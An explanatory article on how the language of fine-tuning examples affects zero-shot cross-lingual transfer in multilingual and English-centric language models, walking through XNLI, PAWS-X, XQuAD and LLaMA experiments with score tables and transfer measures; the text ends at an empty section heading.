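# The choice of source language for fine-tuning, its effect on zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, and why it matters less in larger language models

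## What does it mean to fine-tune in one language and use the model in another?

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Developers often fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on examples of a task, and the examples are often all in one language. The model then usually improves at the task in other languages too, without any examples in them. Researchers call this zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. The source language is the language of the examples, and the target language is the one in which the fine-tuned model is tested.

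The effect is useful because training examples are plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages. The examples could be in any language, but most developers choose English. Since about 2021, researchers have been testing whether English is the best choice and, more recently, whether the choice still matters much in a large model.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and size

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts missing pieces of text, and after each prediction an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answer more probable. Parameters are the numbers inside the network that determine its output, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Multilingual BERT, a Google model used in much of the early research, has 179 million parameters (Wu and Dredze, 2019, *Beto, Bentz, Becas*). It learned by filling in words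 hidden in sentences. The largest model in Meta's Llama 2 family has 70 billion parameters, nearly 400 times as many. It learned by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) over 2 trillion tokens of text.

Fine-tuning continues to adjust a pretrained model's parameters, using examples of the desired behaviour. It uses far less data than pretraining, typically a few thousand to a few hundred thousand examples. With BERT, researchers add a small final layer that converts the network's internal state into one of a fixed set of labels, then train on the examples three or four times. Models that write text don't need this layer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they learn to imitate full answers to questions or instructions. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), requires only problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts the problems,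 and the training rewards correct attempts. In each case, the training examples have to be in some language.

### The languages of the pretraining text

How well fine-tuning in one language carries over to another depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, compared multilingual BERT with the English BERT on named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations. They fine-tuned each model in one language and tested it in another. The English BERT scored near zero when the two languages used different scripts. Multilingual BERT scored between 40% and 70% even for pairs of languages with almost no word fragments in common.

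Multilingual BERT is a multilingual model in the strict sense, because its developers deliberately pretrained it on substantial amounts of text in many languages. Its corpus was Wikipedia in 104 languages, with the small Wikipedias sampled more heavily and the large ones less. An English-centric model is pretrained mostly on English, with small amounts of other languages. Llama 2 is the best-documented case. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used a language-identification program and found that the corpus was 89.70% English, 8.38% unidentified (part of it computer code), 0.17% German, 0.16% French and 0.13% Chinese, with smaller shares of some twenty other languages. They warned that the model might not be suitable for use in languages other than English.

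Those shares are tiny, but the corpus contains 2 trillion tokens. If German documents are of average length, a 0.17% share is still more than 3 billion tokens. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that mixing in even a small amount of such text can improve a model's abilities across languages.

Few developers publish the share of each language in their training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose, reports that Meta described its language-identification method for Llama 3.1 but not the resulting proportions. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) therefore estimated the proportions by having each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting the languages in the output. Their estimates put English at 92.3% for Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's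 Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, compared with 43.0% in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. On Llama 2, where the true proportions are known, the method ranked the languages in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80), which supports the ordering more than the exact percentages. Still, it seems safe to conclude that the distinction between English-centric and multilingual models has become less clear, and that several recent models with broad language coverage were trained mostly on English text.

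### One experiment, step by step

Many of these experiments use natural language inference, a task in which the model receives two sentences and must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You don't have to stay there" implies "You can leave." The standard multilingual test is XNLI (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), which covers 15 languages, including English, French, Swahili and Urdu.

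The experiment begins with an English training set of 392,702 labelled sentence pairs. A machine translation system translates it into each of the 14 other languages, and every translated pair keeps the label of its English original. The researcher fine-tunes a separate copy of one pretrained model on each of the 15 training sets, then tests every copy in all 15 languages with no further training. The test has 5,010 pairs per language, which professional translators produced from English. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The results are 225 accuracy scores, arranged in a table with a row for each source language and a column for each target language.

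Translation keeps the comparison fair, though not perfectly. Conneau and colleagues found a pair in which the English "upright" had become "sitting upright" in Chinese, which turned an implication into a contradiction. Such cases were rare. When bilingual annotators relabelled the pairs, they agreed with the official label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. Uneven machine translation is probably a bigger problem, because a language with a poor translation system gets a poorer training set and may look like a worse source than it is.

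A smaller table is easier to take in. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT for named entity recognition in four languages and obtained these F1 scores (a measure, out of 100, that penalises both missed names and false ones):

| Fine-tuned in | Tested in English | Tested in German | Tested in Dutch | Tested in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.70 | 69.74 | 77.36 | 73.59 |
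| German | 73.83 | 82.00 | 76.25 | 70.03 |
| Dutch | 65.46 | 65.68 | 89.86 | 72.10 |
| Spanish | 65.38 | 59.40 | 64.39 | 87.18 |

Each row shows one fine-tuned model's scores across the languages, and each column compares the source languages for one target. The highest score in each column is on the diagonal, where the source and target languages are the same. Transfer also depends on direction, since English examples helped with Dutch more than Dutch examples helped with English. But the four training sets are separate collections of news text, not translations of one another, so high scores across a row could come from better data as easily as from a better source language.

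Such tables can be very large. In *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense (2025) fine-tuned each pretrained model separately on up to 78 source datasets and tested the resulting models on 118 target datasets, producing more than 9,000 scores per pretrained model.

Current models complicate the procedure because they can often do much of a task before any fine-tuning. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) therefore measures each model's baseline score on every combination of task and language, fine-tunes the model on one combination, and scores it again on all of them. The change in score is the transfer. The gap between the baseline and the maximum score is the headroom, which limits how much any source language can add. A model that starts at 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, whichever source language is used.

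### Measuring transfer

Four measures recur in this research. An invented table with three languages is enough to work them all out. Suppose that fine-tuning one model on one task gives these scores out of 100:

| Fine-tuned in | Tested in English | Tested in German | Tested in Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 66 | 48 | 68 |
| German | 81 | 75 | 54 | 70 |
| Swahili | 72 | 60 | 60 | 64 |

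Relative zero-shot ability, a measure from Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, expresses how much of the benefit of target-language examples a source language can replace. For a source S and a target T it is

Z(S→T) = (score in T after fine-tuning on S) ÷ (score in T after fine-tuning on T).

Z is 48 ÷ 60, or 0.80, from English to Swahili, and 54 ÷ 60, or 0.90, from German to Swahili. The division corrects for some target languages being harder for the model than others. Z is 1 by definition when the source and target are the same language, but it can be higher than 1 for other pairs. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), which put the examples into the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, found that the target language was its own best source in only about 24% of cases.

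A source language's advantage over English is its Z minus English's Z for the same target. With German as the source and Swahili as the target, the advantage is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Averaged over all three targets, German's Z is 0.933 and English's is 0.893, an advantage of 0.04. Each average includes a 1 for the language's transfer to itself, and the two 1s cancel in the subtraction.

Source spread is the difference in average target-language score between the best and the worst source language, with model and task held fixed. Here German averages 70 and Swahili 64, so the spread is 6 points. This measure bears most directly on whether the choice of source language matters. It has a weakness when the same languages serve as sources and targets, because each average then includes one score that involved no transfer. Leaving those scores out can distort the comparison further. English would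 then average 57, German 67.5 and Swahili 66, putting English last largely because only its average would exclude the English test, which is the easiest. A cleaner solution is to test in languages that are not used as sources. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, kept Telugu out of all their training sets for a related purpose, to measure generalisation to a language unseen in fine-tuning.

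The seen-unseen gap is the difference in score between languages included in fine-tuning and languages left out. In the invented table, the diagonal scores (90, 75 and 60) average 75 and the other six average 63.5, so the gap is 11.5 points.

It is tempting to treat the last two measures as one. If a model does almost as well in languages it was not fine-tuned on, surely it no longer matters which language the examples were in? The arithmetic does not bear this out. Each line below changes the original table in a different way:

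| Change to the original scores | Source spread | Seen-unseen gap |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 11.5 |
| Add 6 points to every score off the diagonal | 6 | 5.5 |
| Add 6 points to the German-tuned model's scores in English and Swahili only | 10 | 9.5 |
| Take 3 points from each of those two scores, and add 3 to the Swahili-tuned model's scores in English and German | 2 | 11.5 |

The gap compares the diagonal with everything else, while the spread compares the rows, so either can change without the other. If transfer improves equally from every source, the gap falls by more than half and the spread stays the same. If it improves only from the source that was already best, the gap shrinks and the spread grows. If a weak source gains what a strong one loses, the spread can fall to a third of its size with no change in the gap. The spread has to disappear only if the gap closes completely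 for every source and target.

Relative zero-shot ability can also change when the zero-shot score does not. If Swahili examples became more effective and the Swahili-tuned model scored 64 in Swahili instead of 60, Z from English to Swahili would fall from 0.80 to 0.75 without any change in the English-tuned model.

*A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) reports that larger models can have a smaller performance gap between languages seen and unseen in fine-tuning. This finding concerns how well fine-tuning transfers to unseen languages. Testing whether different source languages also give more similar results in larger models requires comparing them at several model sizes.

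### How English became the default

English became the usual source language mainly because the labelled data was in English. Conneau and colleagues observed in 2018 that systems generally learned from data in a single language, usually English, and that annotating examples in every language was unrealistic. Their XNLI benchmark therefore paired an existing English training set with test sets in 15 languages. A year later, Wu and Dredze used English training data for all five of their tasks and measured transfer to 38 other languages. They also chose their training settings, such as the number of passes through the data, based on English results.

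The benchmark *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) then made the habit standard. It collected nine tasks in 40 languages and supplied only English training examples for the tasks that involved fine-tuning. For some tasks, this meant leaving out existing training data in other languages. The source data for its task of labelling each word's part of speech covered 90 languages, but XTREME used only the English training sentences. It did the same with TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset with training questions in several languages. Turc and colleagues point out that XGLUE, another benchmark of the period, also cut its training sets down to English.

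Hu and colleagues had practical reasons for using English as the source language in their benchmark. Many tasks had no training data in other languages, most earlier work used English, and with one source language each model needed training only once per task. They wrote that English was "not generally the best source language" for all targets, but kept it as the most useful setting in practice. The successor benchmark, *XTREME-R* (2021), again focused on transfer from English, on the grounds that zero-shot testing is the most effective way to measure how much multilingual knowledge a pretrained model has.

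One source language may well be enough for that purpose. But if a benchmark has only English training data, its users can measure how well fine-tuning on English examples transfers to other languages, but not whether German or Russian examples would transfer better. The habit of fine-tuning in English began with classifiers and has continued with large language models, whose fine-tuning Dhaliwal and colleagues still described as "predominantly English-centric" in April 2026.

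## Is English the best source language for multilingual models?

On the standard tests, a multilingual model often does better across languages after fine-tuning in German or Russian than after fine-tuning in English. But most of those tests consist of text translated from English, and the advantage shrinks or disappears in the few direct comparisons on text originally written in the target language.

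The main evidence comes from Turc and colleagues, whose 2021 comparison was the first broad test of English as the default. At least one similar study, *Analysing The Impact Of Linguistic Features On Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2021), came out a month earlier, but it looked for the best source for each target separately. Some of its results were odd, such as German being the best source for Greek in part-of-speech tagging, and Basque the best for Korean. Turc and colleagues wanted a single source language that would work well for many targets, including ones a developer might not know about yet.

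### Fifteen source languages and two models

They fine-tuned two multilingual models. Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, has only an encoder, the part of a network that processes input text. Google's mT5-Base, which was trained on web text in 101 languages, has an encoder of similar size and a decoder that generates the answer as text.

The first experiments used XNLI, with all 15 languages as sources, and PAWS-X, a seven-language dataset in which the task is to judge whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing. In both datasets, the training examples are English originals and their machine translations. The table shows each source language's average advantage over English in relative zero-shot ability, multiplied by 100, for all the PAWS-X languages and some of the XNLI languages.

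| Source language | XNLI, mBERT | XNLI, mT5 | PAWS-X, mBERT | PAWS-X, mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | +2.0 | +2.2 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | +1.8 | +1.4 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Russian | +1.6 | +2.5 | | |
| French | +1.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Bulgarian | +0.6 | +3.0 | | |
| Chinese | −0.1 | +2.8 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| Korean | | | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| Japanese | | | −5.4 | +1.5 |
| Swahili | −2.9 | +0.5 | | |
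| Thai | −9.4 | +0.5 | | |
| Urdu | −11.4 | −0.7 | | |

German beat English in all four columns, and Russian beat it on XNLI with both models. This is surprising, because the German and Russian examples were machine translations of the English ones and should, if anything, have been slightly worse. German's lead doesn't depend on including German as a target, since it is still about 2.1 points with mBERT and 2.4 with mT5 across the 13 XNLI targets other than English and German. The leads are a little smaller in raw accuracy, because relative ability divides each score by a number below 1.

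Russian's lead depends more on which target languages are tested. With mBERT, Russian beat English by an average of 3.7 points on the eight targets that don't use the Latin alphabet (Russian is one of them), but trailed it slightly on the rest. Fine-tuning mBERT on Chinese PAWS-X examples instead of English ones raised scores by 5.8 points on Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but lowered them by 3.5 on the European languages. The best source language could easily be different on a benchmark with a different mix of targets.

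A translated training set may beat its original because machine translation adds small errors, which stop the model from relying too closely on the details of its examples. Turc and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning separately on the professional translations in the XNLI test set and on machine translations of the same pairs, then evaluating both on XNLI's separate development set. German, Spanish and Russian beat English by 1.2, 1.5 and 0.6 points with human translations, and by 0.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points with machine translations.

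Because the results were similar, errors peculiar to machine translation are an unlikely explanation. Translation in general could still have had an effect, because in both versions English was the only source language with original text, and the evaluation data in the other 14 languages was also translated.

### The exception: question answering with mT5

In XQuAD, the model reads a passage and finds the words that answer a question. Turc and colleagues fine-tuned models on 80,000 English questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, or on German or Russian machine translations of them. They measured performance by F1, which here reflects how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one. Across the eight target languages other than English, German and Russian, mBERT averaged 55.6 with English examples, 0.5 points more with German and 2.8 more with Russian.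 The order reversed with mT5-Base, which averaged 65.1 with English examples, 3.0 points less with German and 4.2 less with Russian.

The test's content may be part of the reason. Some answers are English names that the translators left unchanged, such as "Lady Gaga". In Greek, 9.4% of the answers are entirely in unaccented Latin characters, the highest share among the non-Latin scripts, and Greek performance also fell most when the source language was switched to German or Russian. English had no advantage as a source language for mBERT on the same test, but mBERT can only mark a span of words in the passage, whereas mT5 writes its answer and sometimes translates it by accident.

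The English examples were also the only ones that had not been translated. To remove that advantage, the researchers used TyDi QA, whose questions come from native speakers. They machine-translated 6,800 Finnish questions into English, German and Russian, and fine-tuned mT5-Base on each version. Across six other target languages, English still beat German by 4.8 points, Russian by 10.2 and the original Finnish by 2.1. With 14,000 Arabic questions instead, English again beat German and Russian, but the original Arabic beat English by 9.6 points. So English was not always the best source even for question answering with mT5, although the Arabic result mixes the effect of the language with the benefit of untranslated data.

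Pretraining seems to be a large part of the explanation. The published mT5 was pretrained on 1 trillion tokens, with more text from languages that had larger datasets. Turc and colleagues pretrained another version on 32 billion tokens, sampling every language equally. With this version, fine-tuning on German beat fine-tuning on English by 0.5 points on XQuAD's eight other target languages, and fine-tuning on Russian beat English by 1.6. On the translated TyDi QA questions, German and Russian were both within a point of English.

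It is unclear whether equal sampling or shorter training caused the difference. The researchers also tried short training with the usual sampling, but that model transferred very badly to languages with little data. Even with Russian examples, the equal-sampling model averaged 60.5 on the eight targets, below the published model's 65.1 with English examples.

### How much the source language mattered to each model

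On XNLI, the choice of source language affected mBERT far more than mT5-Base, although their encoders are about the same size. The gap between the best and worst source languages was 13.4 points for mBERT, from German (+2.0) to Urdu (−11.4), but only 3.7 points for mT5-Base, from Bulgarian (+3.0) to Urdu (−0.7).

Most of mBERT's spread comes from Urdu and Thai. Without them, the spreads would be 4.9 points for mBERT and 3.3 for mT5. Urdu's result probably reflects a poor training set, since Urdu trailed English by only 0.9 points in the experiment with human translations. In *XNLI 2.0*, Upadhyay and Upadhya (2023) found many errors in the official machine-translated training data. For example, a sentence about a broken Walkman was translated into Swahili as "My broke my sasa sasa sasa up up up up up up". They retranslated all the training sets with Google Translate and fine-tuned the base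 version of XLM-R, a multilingual encoder pretrained on 100 languages, in each of the 15 languages. Fine-tuning on Urdu then gave an average accuracy of 75.0% on the original XNLI tests, compared with 73.1% for English, and the spread across the 15 source languages was 2.2 points.

Even that small spread should be interpreted with caution. The developers of XLM-R had reported 76.2% with English examples, 3.1 points more than Upadhyay and Upadhya obtained with the same model and source language. The details of fine-tuning can evidently matter more than the choice of source language.

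Thai trailed English as a source language by 5.8 points even with human translations, so poor machine translation can't be the main cause of the gap. mBERT handled Thai badly in general, as Turc and colleagues note, while mT5 had little trouble with it. Broader pretraining can apparently narrow the performance gap between source languages without a larger encoder.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. mT5-Base has more parameters because of its decoder, and the fine-tuning procedures differed. The researchers always trained mBERT for five passes through the data, but for mT5 they kept the version that did best on development data in the source language. This selection may have protected mT5 from the worst effects of a bad training set. But *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* (2020) cites earlier evidence that selecting a model this way can also make zero-shot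 scores vary considerably.

### How translation can create an advantage

Turc and colleagues' control did not compare translated German with *translated English*. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) had already made a similar comparison in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*. They machine-translated the English training set into Spanish and Finnish, and then back into English, which produced English text with the traits of a translation. They fine-tuned the large version of XLM-R on each training set and tested it on XNLI, on 2,490 new pairs that native speakers had written in Spanish, and on a professional English translation of those pairs.

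| Training examples | XNLI, average of 15 languages | Pairs written in Spanish | The Spanish pairs in English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 81.0 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| English, translated to Spanish and back | 83.1 | 81.4 | 78.6 |
| English, translated to Finnish and back | 83.2 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Spanish translation | 82.9 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Finnish translation | 83.4 | 81.1 | 78.3 |

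On XNLI, models fine-tuned on back-translated English scored about 2 points higher than those fine-tuned on the original English, and about the same as those fine-tuned on the Spanish and Finnish translations. Nearly all of the gain came from translation rather than from the language of the examples. The gain disappeared on test pairs written in Spanish, but a smaller gain returned when the same pairs were translated into English.

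The cause appears to be word overlap. XNLI's translators worked on the two sentences of each pair separately, so a word that occurs in both English sentences may be translated differently in each. A model fine-tuned on the original English learns to treat shared words as a sign that the first sentence implies the second, so it predicts too few implications in the translated tests. It labelled 27.0% of the non-English pairs as implications, when the correct share is 33.3%. After fine-tuning on examples translated to Finnish and back, the figure was 33.1%. But the back-translated examples gave worse results on an English test of antonyms, where the model scored 60.6%, compared with 78.4% after fine-tuning on the original English.

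A gain of 2 points from translation alone is about as large as the lead that German and Russian had over English on XNLI. It would also explain why 12 of the 14 other source languages beat English there with mT5, and why all 14 did in Upadhyay and Upadhya's experiment. English probably lost to so many languages because its examples were the only ones that didn't resemble the translated tests, not because it is the worst source of the 15. The same caution applies when the examples are in the prompt. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* found English to be the worst source in about 16% of its experiments, all of which used parallel versions of the same test questions.

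Translation can't explain everything. It doesn't obviously explain the differences among the translated sources, such as German's 4-point lead over Hindi with mBERT. It also seems a poor explanation for mBERT's 2.8-point gain from Russian in question answering. XQuAD's translators worked on the questions and passages together, which keeps the wording consistent, and back-translating the training data changed XLM-R's average XQuAD score by at most half a point. The gain from Russian may well be a real effect of the language.

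*Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) later found a similar pattern across more tasks. Adding machine translations in all the target languages to the English training data raised XLM-R's accuracy by 4.2 points on XNLI and 3.6 on PAWS-X, but by only 0.2 on Amazon reviews that customers had written in six languages. The type of task also matters, since accuracy fell by 1.5 points on XCOPA, a translated test of commonsense reasoning.

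### How translation can hide a difference

Translation errors can also make source languages look more alike than they are. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, asked native speakers to relabel 200 XNLI test pairs in each of three languages. The speakers agreed with the official label 90.5% of the time in English, 66.5% in Hindi and 60% in Urdu. Agreement was higher with Google's machine translations than with XNLI's professional ones, at 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu.

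Simple arithmetic shows how wrong labels compress the differences. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, that the errors are divided evenly between the two other labels, and that they are unrelated to the model's own mistakes. A model with true accuracy *a* will then appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)(e ÷ 2) = e ÷ 2 + a(1 − 1.5e).

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, every measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 1.5e. With 30% of the labels wrong, a true difference of 4 points between two source languages will look like 2.2 points. The real error rates are uncertain, because annotators disagree to some extent even about good text, but differences in Urdu and Hindi could shrink substantially.

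### Tests written in the target language

In *XNLIeu*, Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of test directly, with Basque as the target language. They fine-tuned the base version of XLM-R three times in each of the 15 XNLI languages and tested it on three sets of Basque sentence pairs. The first was a machine translation of the English test, and the second was the same translation corrected by professionals. For the third, Basque speakers wrote three new sentences to go with each of 207 sentences from recent Basque news, making 621 pairs.

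| Fine-tuned in | Machine-translated test | Corrected translation | Written in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.0 | 73.4 | 65.3 |
| Spanish | 70.3 | 73.7 | 65.0 |
| German | 70.4 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| Russian | 69.7 | 72.9 | 62.2 |
| Arabic | 71.2 | 73.9 | 61.9 |
| Urdu | 65.0 | 66.5 | 56.0 |

Of the 15 source languages, English ranked 13th on the machine translation, 7th on the corrected translation and 1st on the pairs written in Basque. Arabic went from 1st to 14th. Excluding Urdu, whose faulty training set was probably used again, the sources were within 2.1 points of one another on the corrected translation and 3.4 on the pairs written in Basque.

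Heredia and colleagues suggest that closeness between languages and the number of loanwords matter more in text written in Basque. That is plausible for Spanish, which most Basque speakers also know, but less so for English. A more likely reason for the English result is that only the English training examples were originals, so this time they resembled the test set most. The test set also has only 621 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2 points, so English's 1.8-point lead over German could easily be chance. Its 3.4-point lead over Arabic is harder to attribute to chance.

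Using training and test data from native writers avoids the translation problem, but the examples then differ between source languages. For part-of-speech tagging, *MasakhaPOS* (2023) cites a finding that Romanian was the best source for more languages than any other in Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts. English did better in *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*, by Yamauchi and Katsurai (2026). They fine-tuned mBERT and three small language models to label each sentence of a research abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion, using abstracts from journals in nine languages. English and Japanese were consistently strong sources, while French and Russian were among the weakest.

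This comparison between languages is hardly fair, since there were 20,000 English abstracts and only 1,163 Russian ones. The amount of data can't explain all the differences, though, because French had the second-largest collection and still did badly. The Russian result has a simpler explanation. The Russian abstracts contained no background sentences, so a model fine-tuned on them had no examples of one of the five labels.

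## Is English the best source language for a model trained mostly on English?

English is often not the best source language, even when a model was trained mostly on English text. In the largest comparison, which used natural language inference, English was among the worst sources at every size of Meta's LLaMA model. On other tasks the choice of source made less difference, and English was sometimes the best.

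The case for English is that an English-centric model is far better at English than at any other language, so it should learn a task more easily from English examples. Those examples are also usually originals, without translation errors.

The argument against English is that a task learned in it may not carry over to other languages. A model can fit English examples partly by relying on English words and phrases, and training only on English does nothing to discourage this. A model trained mostly on English knows much less Greek, so to learn from Greek examples it may have to connect the text to what it already knows from English, and that connection could be useful in other languages. *Only for the Unseen Languages, Say the Llamas* (Schlenker, Kunz and colleagues, 2025) makes the related suggestion that a heavy English bias from pretraining may hinder the transfer of knowledge about a task.

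Both effects could operate at once, and only experiments can show which is larger.

### Three model families and four tasks

The main experiment comes from Ye, Tao and Kong (2023), in *Language Versatilists vs. Specialists*. They compared one multilingual family of models with two English-centric ones:

| Model family | Parameters | Pretraining text | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 560 million, 1.7 billion, 7.1 billion | 341 billion tokens in 46 languages, plus computer code | about 30% |
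| Pythia | 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion | 207 billion tokens | about 97% |
| LLaMA | 6.7 billion, 13 billion, 32.5 billion | up to 1.4 trillion tokens | about 99% |

They fine-tuned each of the nine models separately in all 15 XNLI languages, using 9,000 examples per language instead of the full training sets. For three other tasks, they fine-tuned and tested in English, French and Chinese. These tasks were LogiQA (multiple-choice questions from logical reasoning tests), XCOPA (choosing the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They used Google Translate to create the training examples that didn't already exist in French or Chinese.

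The researchers fine-tuned every model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged. They trained each model for three passes through the data, with the same settings. On the three multiple-choice tasks, they took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the model had to write an answer only on GSM8K. The wording around each question was in English, whatever the language of the question.

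### English-centric models can transfer as well as multilingual ones

The three models with about 7 billion parameters had these average accuracies after fine-tuning on English examples. The XNLI average covers 15 languages, and the others cover three.

| Model | XNLI | LogiQA | XCOPA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B | 62.2 | 24.4 | 51.4 | 11.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 59.6 | 30.1 | 51.4 | 9.6 |
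| LLaMA 6.7B | 61.4 | 34.3 | 72.3 | 17.5 |

BLOOM was no better than chance on LogiQA, and neither BLOOM nor Pythia learned much on XCOPA, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model can't transfer a skill it hasn't learned, so LLaMA's lead on these tasks probably has more to do with its general ability than with languages.

BLOOM and LLaMA had similar average scores on XNLI but differed widely in individual languages. LLaMA was 16 points better in German, 13 in Russian and 22 in Bulgarian, while BLOOM was 15 to 17 points better in Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese. Each model did well in the languages it had seen in pretraining, but LLaMA did so with very little text in each language other than English. Ye and colleagues estimate that its corpus contained about 4 gigabytes each of German, Russian, Bulgarian, French and Spanish, roughly a thousandth of the amount of English. BLOOM's corpus had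 about 50 times as much French as LLaMA's, yet LLaMA scored slightly higher in French.

LLaMA was also trained on about four times as much text as BLOOM, which makes the comparison unfair. Pythia was trained on less text than BLOOM. Averaged over all 15 source and 15 target languages, the XNLI scores were 63.9 for BLOOM, 62.7 for Pythia and 62.1 for LLaMA. Deliberate multilingual pretraining therefore gave only a small advantage on average, although it made a large difference for particular languages.

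### English was a poor source for natural language inference

The next table compares English with the best source language on XNLI. Each figure is an average over the 15 target languages.

| Model | English examples | Best source language | English's rank out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 52.4 | Spanish, 55.4 | 3rd |
| Pythia 1.4B | 53.6 | Greek, 60.4 | 10th |
| Pythia 6.9B | 59.6 | Chinese, 67.3 | 12th |
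| LLaMA 6.7B | 61.4 | Greek, 67.8 | 12th |
| LLaMA 13B | 64.0 | Greek, 70.6 | 13th |
| LLaMA 32.5B | 67.5 | Greek, 74.7 | 14th |
| BLOOM 560M | 49.7 | Spanish, 59.1 | 8th |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 57.0 | Arabic, 63.9 | 9th |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 62.2 | Arabic, 69.1 | 11th |

English was never the best source language, and in all three families it ranked lower in larger models. In LLaMA, it trailed the best source by 6.4 to 7.2 points, about three times the gap that Turc and colleagues found between English and the better sources, German and Russian, in multilingual models. Greek did surprisingly well, given that it was almost absent from LLaMA's pretraining text.

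In LLaMA 6.7B, Greek examples beat English ones by an average of 2.3 points in the five target languages with a little pretraining text (Bulgarian, German, Spanish, French and Russian) and by 10.0 points in the eight others, not counting Greek and English. On the English test, English examples scored 86.9% and Greek ones 80.7%, but German examples did slightly better than both, at 87.8%.

One would expect this pattern if English examples tied the task to English. The model did well in English and other languages it had already learned, but much worse in languages it had barely learned. Fine-tuning in the target language was usually safer, since on average only about two of the other 14 source languages gave better results.

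There are at least two other explanations, though. One is translation, since English was again the only source language with original rather than translated examples. If back-translating the English examples helped LLaMA as much as it helped XLM-R, translation would account for about a third of English's deficit. It would not explain why Greek beat Spanish by 3.5 points in LLaMA 6.7B, since both sets of examples were translated.

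The English wording of the prompts may matter more. In the Arabic test, each prompt placed two Arabic sentences inside an English question, and the model had to choose among the English words "Yes", "No" and "Maybe". Fine-tuning on Greek included thousands of prompts that mixed English with another language, while fine-tuning on English included none. English could have done worse partly because its training prompts were the least like the test prompts, and fully translated prompts might have produced a smaller deficit.

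### The other tasks are less clear

For LLaMA, the average accuracies across English, French and Chinese were as follows:

| Task | Model size | English examples | French examples | Chinese examples | Source spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 6.7B | 72.3 | 62.9 | 54.6 | 17.7 |
| | 13B | 76.6 | 72.3 | 74.2 | 4.3 |
| | 32.5B | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 2.1 |
| LogiQA | 6.7B | 34.3 | 35.7 | 24.7 | 11.0 |
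| | 13B | 36.8 | 37.5 | 36.5 | 1.0 |
| | 32.5B | 46.6 | 46.8 | 46.5 | 0.3 |
| GSM8K | 6.7B | 17.5 | 17.7 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| | 13B | 25.1 | 25.7 | 22.8 | 2.9 |
| | 32.5B | 39.7 | 41.7 | 38.8 | 2.9 |

English was clearly the best source on XCOPA in the smallest LLaMA, where it beat French by 9.4 points. There were only 400 training examples, and a model may need to know the language well to learn a task from so few. The advantage had disappeared at 32.5 billion parameters, where English came last by a small margin.

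French beat English at every size on both LogiQA and GSM8K, but by at most 2 points. GSM8K has only 250 test questions per language, so an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 3 points. The same questions appear in every language, so averaging over three languages reduces the uncertainty less than it would if each language had different questions. These results give little reason to prefer French, but they also don't support the idea that a model trained mostly on English needs English examples.

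Two source languages can give similar average scores but very different results in a particular target language. After fine-tuning on English, LLaMA 32.5B solved 46.8% of the mathematics problems in English, 46.4% in French and 26.0% in Chinese. After fine-tuning on Chinese, it solved 42.4%, 38.8% and 35.2%, respectively. The averages differ by less than a percentage point, but a developer building a model for Chinese users would have gained about 9 points on Chinese problems by fine-tuning on Chinese instead of English.

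Ye and colleagues concluded that logical reasoning transferred best of the four tasks, because on LogiQA, LLaMA fine-tuned on English scored only about 5 points lower in French and Chinese than in English. On GSM8K, the difference was 14.6 points for the smallest LLaMA and 10.6 for the largest. But the smallest model scored only 37.6% on LogiQA even in English, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so its score didn't have much room to fall in French or Chinese.

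### How the differences changed with size

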